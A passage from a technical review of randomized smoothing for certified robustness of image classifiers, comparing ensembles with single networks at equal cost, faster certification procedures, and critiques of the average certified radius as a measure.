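The comparisons above do not show how much it would help to use several separately trained classifiers after a diffusion denoiser. *DensePure* and *DiffSmooth* list the deep ensembles of Horváth and colleagues as competitors, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* cites ensembles as a separate line of work. The closest measurement is for the ensemble of four older denoisers, which shared one classifier.

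The gain might be small, because all the classifiers would receive the same denoised image and share the denoiser's errors. Testing this would add little to certification time. Zhang and colleagues found that going from one to three ResNet50 passes per denoised ImageNet image increased certification time from 564 to 586 seconds. Three separate ResNet50s should take about as long as the three passes.

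## Comparisons at equal cost and with sound measures

Researchers usually give an ensemble and a single network the same number of noise draws when comparing them, so an ensemble of ten networks does ten times as much computation per image. A fairer test lets the single network use as much computation as the ensemble, either for more draws or for more layers. It also needs a measure other than the average certified radius (ACR), which tends to increase with the number of draws.

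### Training, memory and certification

| Base classifier | Training | Stored weights | Computation per noise draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 run | 1 set | 1 pass |
| k separate networks | k runs | k sets | k passes |
| One network with m masks | 1 run | 1 set | m passes |
| One network with k heads | 1 longer run | Early layers once, late layers k times | Early layers once, late layers k times |

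The five heads of Fang and colleagues need about 2.3 times the computation of one network per draw.

Memory is rarely the obstacle at this size. Ten ResNet110s have 17 million parameters, or about 70 megabytes at four bytes each.

Horváth and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with one ResNet110 and 297 seconds with ten. Training the nine additional networks with Gaussian augmentation takes about 16 hours. After roughly 210 images, the extra certification time exceeds the extra training time. Using ten masks on one network would avoid the 16 hours of training but none of the extra certification time.

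With SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25, nine more training runs take about 39 days, and the break-even point rises to about 12,500 images. Masks therefore save the most time when training is slow and few inputs need certificates.

### More draws for one network

Horváth and colleagues ran a single ResNet110 on a million draws per image to match the number of network evaluations used by ten networks with 100,000 draws. The table shows the results at σ = 0.50.

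| Base classifier and draws | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one, 100,000 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Gaussian, one, 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian, ten, 100,000 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Consistency, one, 100,000 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0% |
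| Consistency, one, 1,000,000 | 0.752 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.4% | 23.0% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| Consistency, ten, 100,000 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% | 19.8% | 0% |

With Gaussian augmentation, the ensemble has a much higher average certified radius (ACR) than the single network. But with consistency regularization, the two ACRs are nearly equal, because a million draws raise the single network's maximum certifiable radius from 1.90 to 2.17. About 15% of the images have votes consistent enough to be certified at r = 2.00, and most of the single network's gain in ACR comes from radii above 1.90.

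Ten networks still certify more images than one network with a million draws at every radius up to 1.75. Over that range, the area under the certified accuracy curve is 0.731 for ten consistency networks and 0.690 for one, a lead of 6%. With Gaussian augmentation, the lead is about 18%.

The single network does better only at r = 2.00, and a higher noise level can reach that radius with less computation. At σ = 1.00, one consistency network certifies 17.4% of the images at r = 2.00 with only 100,000 draws.

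On ImageNet with σ = 1.00, tripling the number of noise samples raised the average certified radius (ACR) of a single consistency-trained network from 1.022 to 1.060, while an ensemble of three networks reached 1.108. At r = 2.0, the ensemble certified 28.6% of the images, and the single network with triple the samples certified 24.6%.

A comparison at equal compute, using the usual 100,000 network evaluations, would give an ensemble of ten networks 10,000 noise draws and a single network 100,000. Suppose a single network has p_A = 0.84 at σ = 0.25, and averaging ten such networks with a correlation of 0.82 raises p_A to 0.86. If the vote counts match these probabilities, the certified radius is 0.261 for the ensemble and 0.246 for the single network. On an image where all votes agree, however, the certified radius is only 0.80 for the ensemble and 0.95 for the single network.

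The comparisons for masks and heads used the same number of draws for each method, not the same amount of computation. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 draws for every method in their time-series tests. Giving the single network 5,000 draws would have matched the computation of five masks and raised the largest radius it could certify by about 22%. Matching the computation of the five heads of Fang and colleagues would give a single network about 230,000 draws and raise its largest certifiable radius by only 5%, which is too little to explain the rise in average certified radius (ACR) from 0.532 to 0.656 with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 1.00.

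### Several small networks or one large network

The same computation could also be used to run a larger network. Horváth and colleagues took as long to certify images with five ResNet20s as with one ResNet110, and as long with fifty ResNet20s as with ten ResNet110s, so we can compare the ACRs within each pair at equal certification time.

| Training method and σ | One ResNet20 | Five ResNet20s | One ResNet110 | Fifty ResNet20s | Ten ResNet110s |
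|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.517 | 0.541 |
| Gaussian, 0.50 | 0.534 | 0.615 | 0.535 | 0.630 | 0.648 |
| Gaussian, 1.00 | 0.538 | 0.590 | 0.532 | 0.597 | 0.607 |
| Consistency, 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.547 | 0.546 | 0.551 | 0.583 |
| Consistency, 0.50 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.756 |
| Consistency, 1.00 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.809 |

At the smaller budget, five small networks do better than one large network under Gaussian augmentation, and about as well or slightly better under consistency regularization. At ten times that budget, the ten larger networks perform best in all six rows. Once averaging has removed most of the variance it can, improving the members helps more than adding new ones.

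At σ = 1.00, an ensemble of three Gaussian-trained ResNet20s has a higher ACR than one ResNet110 (0.579 compared with 0.532) with 47% of the parameters, as it does at σ = 0.25. But the ResNet110 is a weak baseline here. At σ = 0.50 and 1.00, a single Gaussian-trained ResNet20 matches it with 16% of the parameters, so the additional layers bring no benefit. A wider network or a better training method might use the parameters more effectively.

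In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues questioned whether ensembles offer anything that a larger single network cannot. They studied two supposed advantages of ensembles: better uncertainty estimates and better accuracy on data unlike the training data.

An ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement. Abe and colleagues found that equally unsure members disagree about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that disagreement is not a separate warning sign of unfamiliar data. They also found that averaging several copies of a ResNet18 and replacing it with a wider network tended to improve predictions for the same CIFAR-10 images, with a correlation of 0.81.

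For single networks, accuracy on data like the training set largely predicts accuracy on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same pattern. The same was reported for Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO.

They did not measure certified radii, but one can also ask whether an ensemble has larger radii than a single network that is equally accurate under noise. The table compares the Gaussian-trained ensemble of Horváth and colleagues with two single networks from Sun and colleagues at σ = 0.50.

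| Base classifier | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, Gaussian | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| One network, Gaussian, four noisy copies per image | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| One network, reweighted training images | 0.672 | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% | 9.3% |

The ordinary single network is about as accurate as the ensemble at r = 0 but certifies fewer images at every larger radius, so averaging does more here than raise accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained the reweighted network by discarding the images with the lowest p_A partway through training, then using images with larger radii more often. This network matches the ensemble at the larger radii with a tenth of the computation for certification.

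The reweighted network also has the higher ACR at σ = 1.00 (0.736 versus 0.607), while the ensemble has the higher ACR at σ = 0.25 (0.541 versus 0.523). A well-chosen single network can thus provide much of the benefit of a plain ensemble for certified radii too. Averaging several reweighted networks might raise the radii further.

### Stopping early when the answer is clear

Many applications only need to know whether an input is safe up to one chosen radius r. Horváth and colleagues developed adaptive sampling for this case. It stops as soon as there are enough votes to decide.

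1. Choose the class A from a small batch of noisy copies, as in the standard procedure.
2. Draw 100 fresh copies and calculate a lower and an upper confidence bound on p_A.
3. If the lower bound gives a radius of at least r, certify the input. If even the upper bound gives a radius below r, abstain.
4. Otherwise repeat the test with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000. Abstain if the last batch does not certify the input.

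For r = σ, the procedure has to show that p_A is at least 0.84. It certifies if A gets 96 or more votes in the first batch, abstains if A gets 70 or fewer, and otherwise goes on to the next batch.

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false certificate. If each of four tests could wrongly certify with probability 0.001, the total risk could reach 0.004. The procedure therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error of 0.001 equally among the tests, leaving 0.00025 for each. This stricter limit lowers the largest radius that can be proved with a given number of draws, so the last batch has 120,000 draws instead of 100,000. An image that reaches the last batch needs about 31% more draws in total than under standard certification, but with ten consistency networks at r = σ = 0.25, fewer than 1% of the images reached it and 85% finished after the first batch.

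### Stopping when the first members agree

K-consensus aggregation reduces the number of networks the ensemble has to run. Horváth and colleagues rank the networks by their accuracy on noisy validation images. For each noisy copy of the input, they run the best K networks first. If all K predict the same class, that class gets the vote. Otherwise, they run the remaining networks too, and the vote goes to the class with the highest average logit across the whole ensemble.

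The standard certificate still holds because the rule is fixed and applied to each noisy copy separately. The same rule could work with masks by running the remaining masks only when the first few disagree.

With an ensemble of ten consistency-trained ResNet110s at σ = 0.25, setting K = 5 kept the ACR at 0.583 and made certification 1.6 times as fast. Setting K = 2 made it 3.3 times as fast and lowered the ACR to 0.576, which preserved 81% of the ensemble's gain over one network.

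A small ensemble without K-consensus can match the ACR of a much larger one that uses it, with fewer network evaluations. Fifty ResNet20s with K = 2 reached an ACR of 0.544 using nearly eight evaluations per noisy copy, while three ResNet20s without K-consensus reached the same ACR using three.

Adaptive sampling and K-consensus complement each other at large radii. Images that reach the later batches usually have steady votes, so the first K networks tend to agree on them. At r = 0.75, adaptive sampling alone made certification of the ten ResNet110s 5.8 times as fast, and adding K-consensus with K = 5 increased this to 10 times. At r = 0.25, adaptive sampling alone made it 68 times as fast, and adding K-consensus gave no further speed-up.

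The table converts these speed-ups into seconds per image for consistency networks at σ = 0.25, with the certified accuracy in brackets.

| Base classifier and procedure | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, standard | 30 s (65.8%) | 30 s (46.4%) |
| One network, adaptive | 0.9 s (66.0%) | 5.5 s (46.4%) |
| Ten networks, standard | 297 s (70.4%) | 297 s (51.6%) |
| Ten networks, adaptive with K-consensus | 4.4 s (70.4%) | 29 s (52.0%) |

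Horváth and colleagues emphasize that the fast procedure certifies an ensemble of ten networks in no more time than the standard one needs for a single network. But a single network can also use adaptive sampling, and when both do, the ensemble takes about five times as long, half the original ratio of ten. The fast procedure gives only a yes-or-no result at one radius, so it cannot produce an ACR.

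### Cheaper certification with weaker guarantees

Two methods from 2026 reduce the cost much further, but neither gives the guarantee of standard randomized smoothing.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most certifications with a test that takes little compute, which they call a proxy certificate. They first run the standard certification on a few hundred unlabelled images. They then set a threshold so that the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds it for few of the images that failed certification. A new input passes if the network's confidence on one noisy copy of it is above the threshold.

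The guarantee is an average over future inputs. If the original inputs resemble the calibration images, at most 5% will pass even though an attacker has changed the prediction. The error rate can be higher for a particular class or kind of input. An average guarantee may be acceptable for monitoring a large system, but it gives little assurance about any single decision.

An attacker could also try to make a vulnerable input pass, so the target error rate in calibration has to be Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) instead of 5%. At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The last rate cannot be established with 500 calibration images, because the method always adds one error to the count and therefore cannot give a rate below 1/501, or about 0.2%.

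On ImageNet with r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for standard smoothing. It needed 51 network evaluations per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were used to find the predicted class. When standard smoothing checked the images that the proxy had rejected, the combined method approved 72%, slightly more than smoothing alone because of the permitted errors, but it was only 2.4 times as fast as smoothing alone. At r = 0.5, the proxy approved 29%, compared with 55% for standard smoothing.

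The method works with any base classifier, so an ensemble of ten would need 510 evaluations per image instead of 20,000, but Zargarbashi and colleagues did not test ensembles.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once on the clean input instead of on noisy copies. They approximate its response to noise with a linear function, which gives a normal distribution for the logits. They convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and draw 100,000 samples from it. The share of samples in which class A has the highest probability replaces p_A in the radius formula.

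This cut the certification time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 124 to 11 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the time for one network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

Lin and colleagues present the resulting radii as formal guarantees, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. The certified radius makes no allowance for the error of the linear approximation or for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the one derived from normally distributed logits. Their theorem bounds that difference, assuming the logits vary little, but does not bound the error of the linear approximation.

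At σ = 0.5, typical noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28, so the linear approximation would have to hold far from the image. The reported results suggest that it does not. For networks trained without noise, standard smoothing certified 8.4% of the images at r = 0 and none at r = 1.0, while the reported figures for the new method were 85.4% and 75.2%. The new radii are therefore estimates rather than certificates, because the smoothed classifier cannot be right on 85% of the images if direct sampling shows that it fails on most of them.

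Their comparison is also unreliable evidence of how much time ensembles take. It lists 9.2 seconds per image for the ensemble of Horváth and colleagues and 9.8 for a single network, without stating the number of members or any method for saving time.

### The case against the average certified radius

Sun and colleagues give three main reasons to stop using ACR.

A classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily high ACR, because its radius on the images it gets right grows without limit as the number of draws increases. This is not a practical problem on CIFAR-10, where a constant answer is right on 10% of the images and would have an ACR of only 0.38 at σ = 1.00 with 100,000 draws. It is a problem on datasets with one very common class, such as the chlorine series in the mask experiments.

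ACR also depends mostly on easy inputs. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ to the radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to more than 0.75. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the prediction is still wrong. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a high ACR give easy images more influence. Easy images produced gradients 0.45 times as large as those from hard images in Gaussian training, but 4.28 times as large in the best earlier method.

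The number of draws can change which classifier has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, while the other is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9.

| Draws | Constant answer | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 draws, the constant answer stays ahead, although it is wrong on half the inputs.

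Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and found that seven, including the ensemble paper by Horváth and colleagues, claimed a record based on average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. But the ensembles' gains over single networks mostly extend beyond easy images. At σ = 0.50, averaging ten Gaussian-trained networks raised certified accuracy by 3 to 8 points at every radius tested. Switching a single network from Gaussian augmentation to consistency regularization raised it by 9.8 points at r = 1.75 but lowered it by 2.6 points at r = 0.

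### Comparing distributions of p_A

Sun and colleagues recommend estimating p_A with many draws and reporting its distribution over the test images. One base classifier is better than another for any number of draws if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, it gives the correct class a p_A of at least p on more images.

Published tables of certified accuracy already contain much of the information about p_A, because an image has a certified radius of at least r when the lower bound on its p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.50, a radius of 1.00 requires a lower bound of 0.977. One Gaussian-trained network reaches this value on 22.0% of the images, and an ensemble of ten reaches it on 29.8%.

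By this standard, ten networks are better than one at every measured value of p_A with both Gaussian augmentation and consistency regularization. With SmoothAdv, the ensemble is one image behind the single network at two of the eight radii. More draws do not change the underlying p_A, so ten consistency networks no longer nearly tie with one network given a million draws.

The heads with circular teaching and SmoothMix fail this test because their higher ACR comes with lower accuracy at r = 0. The published ACRs and accuracies are not enough to apply the test to the masks.

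When the number of draws is fixed, Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler comparison, which uses the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. The table gives these maxima for CIFAR-10, taken over training methods as well as noise levels.

| Best result at each radius | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet110, Horváth and colleagues | 77.6% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 28.0% | 19.4% | 14.8% |
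| Ten ResNet110s, Horváth and colleagues | 83.4% | 60.4% | 38.8% | 30.4% | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| One network, Sun and colleagues | 81.3% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

The ensemble's lead over single networks from the same study falls from 5.8 points at r = 0 to zero at r = 2.5. The later single networks are within about two points of the ensembles at every radius and slightly ahead at the largest ones. Because the studies used different test images, the last row shows only that the two approaches now perform similarly.

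### What a certified distance leaves out

Even a large certified radius covers only changes that are small in one norm. Brightening every value of an ImageNet image by one level out of 255 is invisible to most people, but it moves the image by about 1.5 in ℓ₂ distance. Rotating or shifting an image can move it much further without changing what it shows. Horváth and colleagues cite other forms of smoothing that certify robustness to rotations and shifts, but each needs its own noise and proof.

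The ℓ₂ radius also gives only a weak guarantee when the change to each pixel is bounded. On ImageNet, an ℓ₂ radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of less than one brightness level. Other work proves that smoothing can certify only very small ℓ∞ radii for high-dimensional inputs, so the problem is not limited to Gaussian noise.

These certificates also assume that the attacker changes only the input to a trained classifier, so they do not cover tampering with the training data. Horváth and colleagues warn that malicious actors could present such certificates to regulators as general protection against real-world threats, even though the results do not yet extend to realistic perturbations.
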